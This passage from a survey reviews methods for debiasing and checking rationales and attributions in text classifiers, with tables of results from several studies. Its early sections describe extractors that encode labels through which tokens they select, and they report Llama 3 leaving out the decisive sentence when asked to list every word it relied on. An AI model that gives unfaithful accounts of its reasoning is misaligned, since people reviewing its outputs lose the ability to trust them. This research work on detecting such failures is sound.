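Neither approach is better in every comparison. The length of Llama's rationales was not fixed, which makes the F1 scores hard to compare, and on some hotel data about half of the fine-tuned model's answers gave no clear label. Much stronger language models are now available, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well prompting could work at its best.

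The attack success rate, the share of reviews for which the attacker flips the prediction, is a more direct test of the mechanism. It was very high against an ordinary predictor on all three beer aspects. With A2I it was around 50%, about the rate expected from a predictor that gives both labels equal probability.

Neither figure is conclusive. An attacker can flip a prediction with a genuine complaint about taste in a review that praises the beer's appearance, so a high rate does not prove that the predictor relies on meaningless tokens. The 50% comes from the same attacker that the predictor trained against. A newly trained attacker would be a stronger test, as a newly trained classifier was in Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter experiments.

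### Faithful to the predictor, misleading about the text

When a predictor answers "positive" because the extractor passed it a full stop, the full stop is a faithful rationale for the predictor's decision. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, computed with that predictor, could both be excellent. But the full stop has no bearing on whether the beer was good, and the rationale omits the words that led the extractor to select the full stop. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues more broadly that these models are less interpretable than people expect.

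Training the predictor separately, as FRESH does, stops it and the extractor from adapting to each other, but the new predictor can still learn any regularity in how the extractor selects text. Jethani and colleagues instead evaluate rationales with a predictor trained on random subsets of the input. These subsets do not depend on the content, so the selection itself carries no information about the label. If the rationale is only a full stop, this predictor should not confidently predict any label.

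This check can still miss cases where the selected words look sensible. Puli and colleagues show that, when rationales must be short, the check can score an encoding rationale above a non-encoding one. They added a penalty for the information carried by the selection itself and used the combined score to test Llama 3 on artificial film reviews. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the two. The prompt asked the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which one applied.

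## Penalties on marked tokens and on the explanation itself

Researchers can also penalise a model for selecting individual tokens, such as "she", or giving them high attribution scores. This is the most direct way to keep "she" out of a rationale, but it makes the results harder to interpret because training changes the same explanations that people later inspect to see whether the debiasing worked.

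### A gender extractor that guides the task extractor

*Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains two select-then-predict models. The first predicts a person's gender, so its extractor learns to pick out the words that reveal gender. The second predicts the person's occupation, with a penalty for selecting those words.

The aim is not to remove every such word. In the sentence "He is a congressman and he is good at singing", both "he" and "congressman" reveal gender, but a classifier that saw neither would probably answer "singer". The occupation extractor should therefore keep a gendered word if the text offers no good substitute. Training works as follows:

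1. The gender extractor and its predictor learn to predict gender from rationales. Their weights then stay fixed.
2. The gender extractor selects token i with probability qᵢ. This gives the token a bias score, or "energy", of bᵢ = −log(1 − qᵢ).
3. The occupation extractor selects the same token with probability pᵢ, which gives a task energy of tᵢ = −log(1 − pᵢ).
4. The occupation extractor pays a penalty D(i) for each token whose bias energy is above a threshold A.

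The constraint and the full loss are

D(i) = tᵢ + (bᵢ − A) if bᵢ > A, and 0 otherwise

L = L_task + λ Ω + γ Σᵢ D(i)

where Ω is the usual penalty on long or scattered rationales and γ sets the strength of the debiasing.

In an invented example, the gender extractor selects "she" with probability 0.95 and "nursing" with probability 0.6. These tokens' bias energies are 3.00 and 0.92. With A = 1.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7, only "she" incurs a penalty. If the occupation extractor lowers its probability of selecting "she" from 0.8 to 0.2, D falls from 3.40 to 2.02. This change reduces the total loss as long as the other terms rise by less than 1.39γ. With A = 0.69, "nursing" would incur a penalty too.

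The gender extractor no longer changes at this stage, so bᵢ − A is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The bias score therefore determines whether a token receives a penalty, but not how strongly training discourages it, so a word just above the threshold is treated the same as "she".

He and colleagues tested the method on biographies from *Bias in Bios* and on online comments that mention gender. Gender F1 measures how well a separate classifier can predict gender from the words the model uses, so lower is better. Re-ranking leaves training unchanged and afterwards picks the task words with the lowest bias energy. Another variant applies the penalty to the selection probabilities instead of the energies.

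| | Occupation accuracy | Gender F1, biographies | Comprehensiveness, biographies | Sufficiency, biographies | Toxicity F1 | Gender F1, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.81 | 0.98 | – | – | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary extractor | 0.80 | 0.98 | – | – | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial training | 0.36 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Re-ranking | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
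| Penalty on probabilities | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Penalty on energies | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The penalty on energies removed most of the gender information from the biography rationales without reducing accuracy. The adversarial baseline looks badly tuned, since adversarial training lowered the scores of the court models described earlier by less than two points.

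The gender score calls for some caution. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if men and women were equally common, so 0.38 suggests that the classifier gave most rationales the same label, perhaps because the fragments were too unlike its training data. A new classifier trained on the debiased rationales would be a harder test.

A better check is to compare, for each occupation, how often the model's predictions recognise the men and the women who hold it. The root-mean-square gap fell from 0.184 with the full text to 0.054. This check matters because the occupation extractor still reads "she" and could pass on the person's gender through a code of the kind described in the previous section. Such a code would leave the rationale clean but would probably widen the gap.

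The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. There are no comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores for the ordinary extractor, so the comparison cannot show that debiasing made rationales more faithful. Re-ranking selects 36% of each biography and the penalised model selects 65%, and longer rationales have an advantage on both measures. The fairest comparison is with the penalty on probabilities, which also selects 65% and scores somewhat worse. For the comments, both measures were 0.00, and the model was just as confident after the rationale, 63% of the text, was removed.

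Rationales of this length are also not very informative, and the good accuracy depends on them. When the researchers set the target at 30% of each comment, toxicity F1 fell to 0.46. In a separate text-generation experiment with GPT-2, a classifier could predict race with 62% accuracy both with and without the method.

In one example, a comment about accepting "only homosexuals, families and orphans" as refugees ends "One slip of the lip and its over". Before debiasing, the toxicity rationale included "homosexuals" and "lip", both of which the gender extractor had also marked ("lip" often occurs as part of "lipstick"). After debiasing, the rationale kept "homosexuals" and dropped "lip", while re-ranking dropped both.

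He et al. consider it fair to keep "homosexuals" because the word often appears in homophobic comments. But much of the work on hate speech treats this correlation in the training data as the bias to remove. The method keeps a gendered word when dropping it would raise the training loss too much, so a strong spurious feature is easily kept.

### Correcting a rationale in plain language

*INTERFAIR* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022) lets users decide such cases. The user sees the predicted occupation, with a task score and a bias score for each word, and can object in ordinary English, for example by writing "Angela Lindvall is a woman's name". GPT-3 translates the comment into a label of "high", "low" or "unchanged" for every token. With 20 worked examples in its prompt, it translated 71.9% of the test comments correctly.

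The system then moves each bias score towards the user's judgement:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × user's score

The user's score is 1 for "high" and 0 for "low". A threshold like the one above or a gradient step on the network's internal state then updates the task rationale, without changing the model's weights.

Ten people used the system on 500 biographies. They could change the prediction in the unconstrained version but not in the constrained one.

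| | Accuracy | Gender F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 80.1 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Constrained, threshold | 80.1 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Constrained, gradient | 80.1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained, threshold | 83.9 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained, gradient | 85.2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The best version beat the 81.1% accuracy of a model given the full text. But the users had read the biographies and could steer the model away from answers that looked wrong, so the improvement of about 25 biographies is partly due to them and does not show that the model relies less on gender. The system also does not retain corrections, so a user has to repeat the same objection for the next biography, as Majumder and colleagues acknowledge.

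In a pilot, five people with no background in machine learning found it confusing to set token scores by hand, because they could not see how this would reduce bias. They found it easier to write a sentence such as "A person's name is unrelated to their profession." Five others who had taken a relevant course had no trouble with the scores.

### Comparing predictions with and without the shortcut

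Another option is to ignore the rationale during training and penalise the model if its prediction changes when the suspect words disappear. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR* (divergence-based regularisation), do this without a list of words. They first fine-tune BERT normally and use Integrated Gradients to find the three tokens in each text that contribute most to the correct label. These count as the shortcut tokens. A second BERT model then trains on

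L = L_task + λ JSD(p_masked, p_original)

where p_original is its prediction from the full text and p_masked its prediction with the shortcut tokens masked. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predictions agree. If the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the full text but 0.6 and 0.4 without the three tokens, the divergence is 0.063.

The three most important tokens are often real evidence for the label. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", for example, the method might mask "excellent", the word that conveys the sentiment. Li and colleagues therefore prefer soft masking, in which a small network predicts the label from the three tokens alone. The more confident its prediction, the more likely the method is to mask them. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and on harder test sets where common shortcuts fail.

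| | BERT | Always masking | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| MultiNLI, hard examples | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Symmetric FEVER, version 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| Symmetric FEVER, version 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

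Soft masking raised accuracy on every hard set and barely lowered it on ordinary data. On PAWS, whose pairs share many words, it was still right less than half the time. Reweighting the examples reached 57.4% accuracy on PAWS but lowered accuracy on the ordinary Quora questions by almost six points.

Soft masking may also mask genuine evidence. The small network could predict a positive review from "excellent" as confidently as from any shortcut, which would lead to masking that word too. The network's accuracy on MultiNLI was 97%, far above what BERT achieved with whole sentences. This may be partly because the method used the correct label to choose the three tokens, from texts that the first model had trained on. The choice of words can then reveal the label, as with the extractors in the previous section.

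The evidence about explanations comes from a single sentence pair. Before debiasing, the model answered wrongly and most of the attribution fell on the name "sweeney". Afterwards, it answered correctly and the attribution was spread over more words. The loss encourages roughly this spread by discouraging any three tokens from mattering too much, and it would do so whether or not those tokens were spurious.

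### Penalising the attribution scores

The attribution scores themselves can also go into the loss. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, write the general form as

L = L_task + λ Φ(r̂, r)

Here r̂ holds the model's attribution scores, scaled from 0 to 1, and r is 1 for each token that people marked as evidence and 0 for the rest. Φ measures how much r̂ and r disagree. It can be the mean squared error, which pushes every score towards exactly 0 or 1, or the order loss, which only requires each marked token to score higher than all the unmarked ones.

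For example, if "she" scores 0.9 and the marked word "nursing" scores 0.3, the squared error is 0.65 and the order loss is 0.44. If "she" falls to 0.4 and "nursing" rises to 0.5, the order loss is zero, but the squared error is still 0.21. The order loss is more lenient, which is useful when the annotations contain mistakes.

The marks can come from annotators who read each text or from a word list applied to every text. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) used a list of 25 words for social groups and pushed the attribution scores of these words towards zero. The group words became less important, and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important. The classifier also produced fewer false positives on text from the *New York Times*.

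A list covers only the groups someone thought of. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) needs no list because it discourages attention that is too concentrated on a few words. However, it had little effect in the comparison of debiased models by Wang and colleagues. Swapping the group words still changed predictions by an average of 2.95 points for race, compared with 3.17 after ordinary training, and by 1.58 for religion, compared with 1.27.

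Training towards human-marked evidence has worked better. Joshi and colleagues found, across two tasks and six datasets, that it barely changed performance on data like the training data but could greatly improve performance on data unlike it. A small number of annotated texts was enough to help. Marking evidence also improved performance on such data more than spending the same time labelling additional texts.

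### When the explanation is part of the loss

After training with a penalty on the explanation, a better-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model has changed. The loss rewards a low importance score for "she", and the model can produce one while still using gender to make its predictions.

Occlusion is an attribution method that scores a word by deleting it and measuring how much the prediction changes. Suppose a biography contains "she" and "her", and the classifier predicts "nurse" if it finds either word. Deleting one of them changes nothing because the other is still there. Both words score zero, so a penalty on these scores would also be zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on gender. Replacing both words with "he" and "his" would reveal the dependence. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in training by masking all the listed words at once, but an unlisted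 word, such as the name of a women's college, could still keep the prediction from changing.

Scores from the *ERASER* benchmark don't fully resolve the objection. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that one can greatly inflate the benchmark's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on normal texts.

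A useful check therefore has to measure something that training did not optimise. He et al. use the gap between men and women, the *DBR* study uses its hard test sets, and the 2020 hate speech study uses the newspaper text. Joshi et al. tested their models on unfamiliar datasets, on edited examples and on sentences written to test one skill at a time. The study of user corrections has no such check, and its weights were frozen, so the model itself did not change. Talukdar et al. trained on human rationales alongside their adversary. They took the scores from a separate attribution method but compared them with the same kind of annotation used in training.

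The choice of test data can greatly affect the measured improvement. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studies reward models, which score the answers of other language models. Training them on human reasons as well as human verdicts raised their agreement with human reasons by 12.13% on data like the training data, but by only 1.4% on data from another domain.

### Detecting bias, choosing models and reducing bias in hate speech detection

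Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this approach in September 2025, using 16 variants of common explanation methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three small language models. Their independent check was again how much a prediction changed when they swapped the group words.

They first tested whether explanations can identify biased predictions. For each comment, they took the largest attribution on any group word and correlated it with how much the prediction changed after the swap. The table gives some results for race. In the "magnitude" versions, a token's score is the length of its vector. The "signed" version averages the vector's entries and keeps the sign. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are percentages for BERT.

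| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, magnitude | 4.81 | 3.02 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, magnitude | 4.82 | 2.99 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 | – |
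| SHAP | 5.99 | 2.30 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.77 | 6.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best methods detected bias fairly well in BERT and less well in Qwen3-4B. Occlusion has an advantage here because deleting a group word is similar to swapping it. Faithfulness scores were a poor guide to how well a method detected bias. DecompX, which passes contributions through the network layer by layer, scored best on both faithfulness measures but had only a moderate correlation.

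Even a correlation of about 0.3 can be useful. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by the gradient's magnitude. Swapping the group words changed predictions in the high-gradient half by 5.02 points on average, compared with 0.09 in the low-gradient half. Asking a language model to judge whether predictions were biased was less reliable. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions, and those changed less than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, which changed by 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

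People can also use the explanations to judge bias, but the method they find easiest to interpret is not always the most useful. In a small study with 48 comments, annotators rated how biased each prediction looked. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the actual movement when they saw absolute occlusion scores, but at only 0.12 when they saw the magnitude of the input times its gradient, which they found easiest to interpret.

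As an earlier section described, explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. For the language models, swapping words, a simpler procedure, ranked the four prompting methods perfectly (a rank correlation of 1), and it often requires less computation than generating explanations.

The explanations worked better as a training signal. Wang and colleagues penalized the average attribution of group words and tuned the penalty's strength separately for each measure of fairness. With Integrated Gradients and BERT, the gap between racial groups in the share of toxic comments missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, and the average movement after swapping fell from 3.6 to 3.0. Accuracy dropped by at most one point. However, the gap in accuracy grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, and the gap in false alarms grew from 1.0 to 3.3.

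Penalising the input times its gradient reduced the movement further, to about 1.5 points. Training on copies with the group words swapped reduced it to about 0.5, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.001. Training on swapped copies uses the same operation as the check, so the circularity objection applies here too. A classifier that gave every comment the same score would also show zero movement, and Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for the combined methods.

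They also tested whether a penalty on the explanation hides the bias from later inspection, by repeating the detection test on the models trained with the attribution penalty. Occlusion and most of the magnitude-based methods still detected the biased predictions about as well as before. Attention became much worse at detecting them, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention, and Integrated Gradients became worse after gradient-based penalties. It is therefore safest to inspect a model with a different kind of explanation from the one used in training.

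The penalty does not need a complete word list. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the gender experiments with only a few pronouns on the list but measured fairness with 222 words per gender.

### Training for faithfulness

The penalties so far are meant to improve fairness, accuracy or agreement with people. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces REGEX, a two-part method meant to make post-hoc attributions more faithful.

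The first makes the classifier robust to small changes in the input. It searches for the small shift in the word embeddings that changes the prediction most and penalises that change. It also penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The second part, explanation-guided training, computes Integrated Gradients for each text and masks the lowest-scoring tokens to get a shortened text x̃. It then pulls the model's attention towards the attributions on both versions:

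L_guide = D_KL(att(x), IG(x)) + D_KL(att(x̃), IG(x))

The method uses no human annotations, and training takes about 2.1 times as long. The table shows sufficiency and comprehensiveness, scaled so that higher is better for both. Each cell gives the score with ordinary training, then the score with REGEX. "Random" means the rationale is a random set of tokens.

| | SST (films) | IMDB (films) | Yelp | Amazon, pantry | Amazon, instruments |
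|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, random | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.16 / 0.52 |
| Sufficiency, Integrated Gradients | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.53 | 0.27 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.58 |
| Sufficiency, DeepLift | 0.42 / 0.71 | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.29 / 0.82 | 0.19 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.82 |
| Comprehensiveness, random | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.16 |
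| Comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.19 |
| Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | 0.25 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.63 | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.56 |

DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, improved greatly on all five datasets. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. On the two Amazon datasets, sufficiency roughly doubled or tripled for both Integrated Gradients and random tokens, while comprehensiveness fell for both. The classifier had become less sensitive to missing words, which raises sufficiency and lowers comprehensiveness regardless of which tokens the explanation selects. On the film and Yelp reviews, Integrated Gradients came to outperform random tokens.

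Most of the improvement came from the robustness training. Without it, DeepLift's scores on SST were 0.42 for sufficiency and 0.17 for comprehensiveness, no better than with ordinary training. Without explanation-guided training, they were still 0.64 and 0.44.

Li and colleagues also trained a new classifier on only the top-scoring words, as in FRESH. Its F1 on Yelp rose from 93.6 to 97.1 with DeepLift scores but fell from 90.4 to 87.1 with plain attention scores. They then trained the same model from four random starting points. The average overlap between the top quarter of words in any two models rose from 0.36 to 0.49, so the explanations depended less on the starting point.

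None of this removes spurious features. If the classifier relies on "she", the second part of the method will make it attend more to that word.

### Training on written explanations

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested a different way of learning from human reasons. They trained models on explanations that people wrote, so that the models write a label and then a free-text explanation. They judged the models' answers on examples where shortcuts fail and did not score the explanations, so circularity is not a concern.

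The researchers trained more than 700 models based on T5, BART and GPT-2 on two tasks, natural language inference and multiple-choice commonsense questions. The models are small by current standards (140 to 774 million parameters). For each task, the researchers built a hard subset of test examples in which the words that correlate with an answer in the training data point to the wrong answer.

On inference, explanations generally helped BART and GPT-2 when there was little training data. With more data, explanations made every model except the larger BART worse on some of the hard examples. They made both T5 models worse on HANS at every training size. On the common-sense questions, explanations mostly helped the larger BART and GPT-2 models and tended to hurt the others when those were trained on the full dataset. Within each family, the larger model usually benefited more.

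The gains were modest even in a favourable case. The table shows results for the larger BART trained on 1,000 inference examples, including the change in points from adding explanations. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched the examples.

| | No explanations | Matching explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
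| Examples edited to change the label | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| Hard subset | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Gap between easy and hard subsets (lower is better) | 14.70 | −2.04 | +4.15 |

Shuffling the explanations turned most of the gains into losses, so their content matters and they do not just act as extra regularisation. The type of explanation matters too. On the common-sense questions, explaining why the right answer is right raised accuracy on the hard subset by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 3.7. Ross and colleagues suggest that the second kind may help less because it is mostly about the wrong answers. Length alone does not seem to be the reason, because explanations cut to the same maximum length still lowered accuracy.

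## Checking that a cleaner rationale reflects a cleaner model

When "she" disappears from a model's rationales after debiasing, the model may have stopped using the word, or the explanation method may be missing it. To investigate, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which words a faithful explanation has to include, or edit the input and see whether the prediction changes. A probe can't settle the question, and neither can an explanation that was part of the training loss.

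### Planted shortcuts

Explanation methods often disagree about the same model. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film review in which one method ranks the word "eastwood" as the most important, two give it the lowest score, and a fourth puts it in the middle. To find out which methods to trust, they developed a test with six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it that don't occur in the dataset.
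2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by the shortcut's rule. Adding these texts makes the training set 20% larger. A separate test set contains only texts with the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Run both on the shortcut test set. The model trained on the mixed data should get nearly everything right, and the other should do no better than chance.
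5. Rank the tokens in each text with every explanation method.
6. Calculate precision, the share of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut.

Step 4 provides the known answer. The models trained on the mixed data averaged 99.9% accuracy, while the others scored 50%, so only the planted tokens could explain the correct predictions.

Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token shortcut, one token determines the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table shows precision on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

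| | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, masked or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
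| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Results also depended on details that papers often leave out. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision from 0.99 to about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between magnitude and signed scores when they used explanations to detect bias.

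Several of the debiasing studies scored their rationales with Integrated Gradients. With a zero baseline, this method failed to rank the planted token first in 71% of the reviews, although BERT's prediction depended on that token. Someone who looked only at the top word would have concluded that the model was mostly free of the shortcut before any debiasing. The figures come from a single training run, and a method may do better at scoring whole paragraphs, as in the court study. But the disappearance of a spurious word from such a method's rationales after debiasing is weak evidence that the model has stopped using it.

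The test also has a limit when researchers apply it to debiasing. Near-perfect accuracy on the shortcut test set shows that the planted tokens should rank first. If debiasing halves the model's reliance on those tokens, accuracy will fall between 50% and 100%, and nobody knows exactly where the tokens should then rank.

### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

In a planted test, the researcher knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't. They used images: X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class, then measured each model's reliance with a spurious score:

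spurious score = P(model predicts the planted class once the signal is added)

They calculated this only for images that the model had previously put in another class. A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal.

When the researchers knew about the hospital tag, the explanations usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the models' explanations and a map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. No method reliably revealed the blur.

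The explanations also gave false positives, highlighting the tag even when the model did not rely on it. When the researchers added the tag to X-rays and explained normal models' predictions, the explanations' similarity to the map of the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, it was 0.73 to 0.81. A debiased model resembles these normal models, so its explanations might still highlight a shortcut it no longer uses. This error would make a successful debiasing method look like a failure, but debiasing studies rarely consider it.

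Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning about spurious signals, people gave models that relied on such signals a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. After a warning, only people who saw scores for named concepts rejected these models, with a median of 2. The median was still 3 among those who saw highlighted pixels. These results may not carry over to text, where readers can recognise a suspicious word. But readers are unlikely to notice a shortcut such as sentence length from highlighted words.

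### Sentences that differ only in gender

Invented tokens are unlike the biases a model picks up from ordinary language. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) uses gender instead. It contains female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books, and BERT had to identify the version. In one dataset, only the words for the grammatical subject change, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the other, all gendered words change, so "Aunt" also becomes "Uncle".

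Only the altered words are associated with the label, so the researchers treated them as the correct explanation. Their score, mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on those words:

MA = Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

Here sⱼ is the attribution of word j, scaled so that the attributions sum to 1, and hⱼ is 1 if word j was altered and 0 otherwise. A method that gives 0.9 to "she", 0.1 to "heart" and 0 to "her" still scores 0.9.

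To see how far fine-tuning corrects the explanations, Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT. They always trained the final classification layer. In some versions they also trained the word embeddings from scratch or fine-tuned them, and in one they fine-tuned both the embeddings and the attention layers. On the dataset with all gendered words altered, accuracy ranged from 98.7% to 99.8% across the versions.

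The explanations differed more than the accuracy did. Updating the embeddings put more of the attribution on the altered words. On this dataset, updating only the embeddings and the classification layer worked better than also fine-tuning the attention layers. Most methods still scored below 0.25 when only the subject's words changed, but often scored above 0.25 when all gendered words changed. A small network trained from scratch, which could not have learned stereotypes from pretraining text, produced better explanations than BERT.

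Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias that affects its explanations. For example, a biased model might treat "kitchen" as evidence of a woman. But every sentence appears under all three labels with only certain words altered, so "kitchen" can't help predict the label, and a model with 99% accuracy must rely mainly on the altered words. Much of the misplaced attribution may therefore come from the explanation methods. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that these methods also assign importance to suppressor variables, words that have no association with the label but help the model interpret other words. A faithful rationale would include such words, but including them would lower the score.

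A low score can therefore result from a biased model or a faulty extraction method. Similarly, an improvement after fine-tuning can result from a change in the model's bias or in how well the method works on that model. Replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word and measuring how much the prediction changes, both before and after fine-tuning, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Explanations of a model that has learned nothing

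An attribution method always ranks some token first, even if the model has learned nothing useful. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used this fact to measure the methods' own biases. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels, and both performed at chance, as expected. Across many such sequences, an unbiased method would rank each position first equally often.

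The table shows how far the methods were from this ideal, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 (a perfectly even spread) to 1. Each figure combines ten training runs.

| | BERT, words and full stops | BERT, full stops and commas | BERT, mixed punctuation | ModernBERT, words and full stops | ModernBERT, full stops and commas | ModernBERT, mixed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
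| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Average of six methods | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The plain gradient favored particular positions most strongly in five of the six columns. ModernBERT's explanations usually depended less on a token's position than BERT's did, but more on its identity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these differences. Both were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly changes the predictions of a model that has learned nothing.

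These results seem to conflict with the nearly perfect scores that Bastings and colleagues reported for gradients on BERT. The studies may have converted gradients into token scores differently, but a more important difference is that the earlier models had a strong signal for the method to detect. A method's own biases probably affect its rankings most when the signal is weak, as it likely is after debiasing removes a dominant shortcut. A new word could then rank first partly because of its position in the sentence.

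Kamp and colleagues found smaller preferences on a task that the models had learned well. They built texts from three sentences that all expressed a cause, or three that did not, in every possible order. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly. BERT's explanations still leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without a cause.

The method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. On the random data, this held in all six position comparisons and four of the six token comparisons. It partly follows from the bias measure, since a method whose distribution is far from several nearly even ones is also likely to be far from an even one. The pattern is still a good reason to distrust an improvement that only one method shows.

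### Editing the shortcut out

Researchers can also test a model without relying on any explanation, by removing a suspected shortcut from the text and measuring how the prediction moves. *UNMASK* automates this test and the search for suspects. For MultiNLI, the inference dataset, it works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as negation in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates from 5,000 examples.
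2. The pipeline merges duplicates. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. This left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that occur unusually often with one label, correcting for the number of tests, and then repeats the check on held-out examples. The pipeline keeps the ten best patterns.
4. A screening step uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The classifier has to predict the associated label more often here than when the pattern is absent.
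5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer.
6. The pipeline compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. The pattern counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant.
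7. The verified patterns then define groups for debiasing, with equal numbers of examples with and without each pattern under every label.

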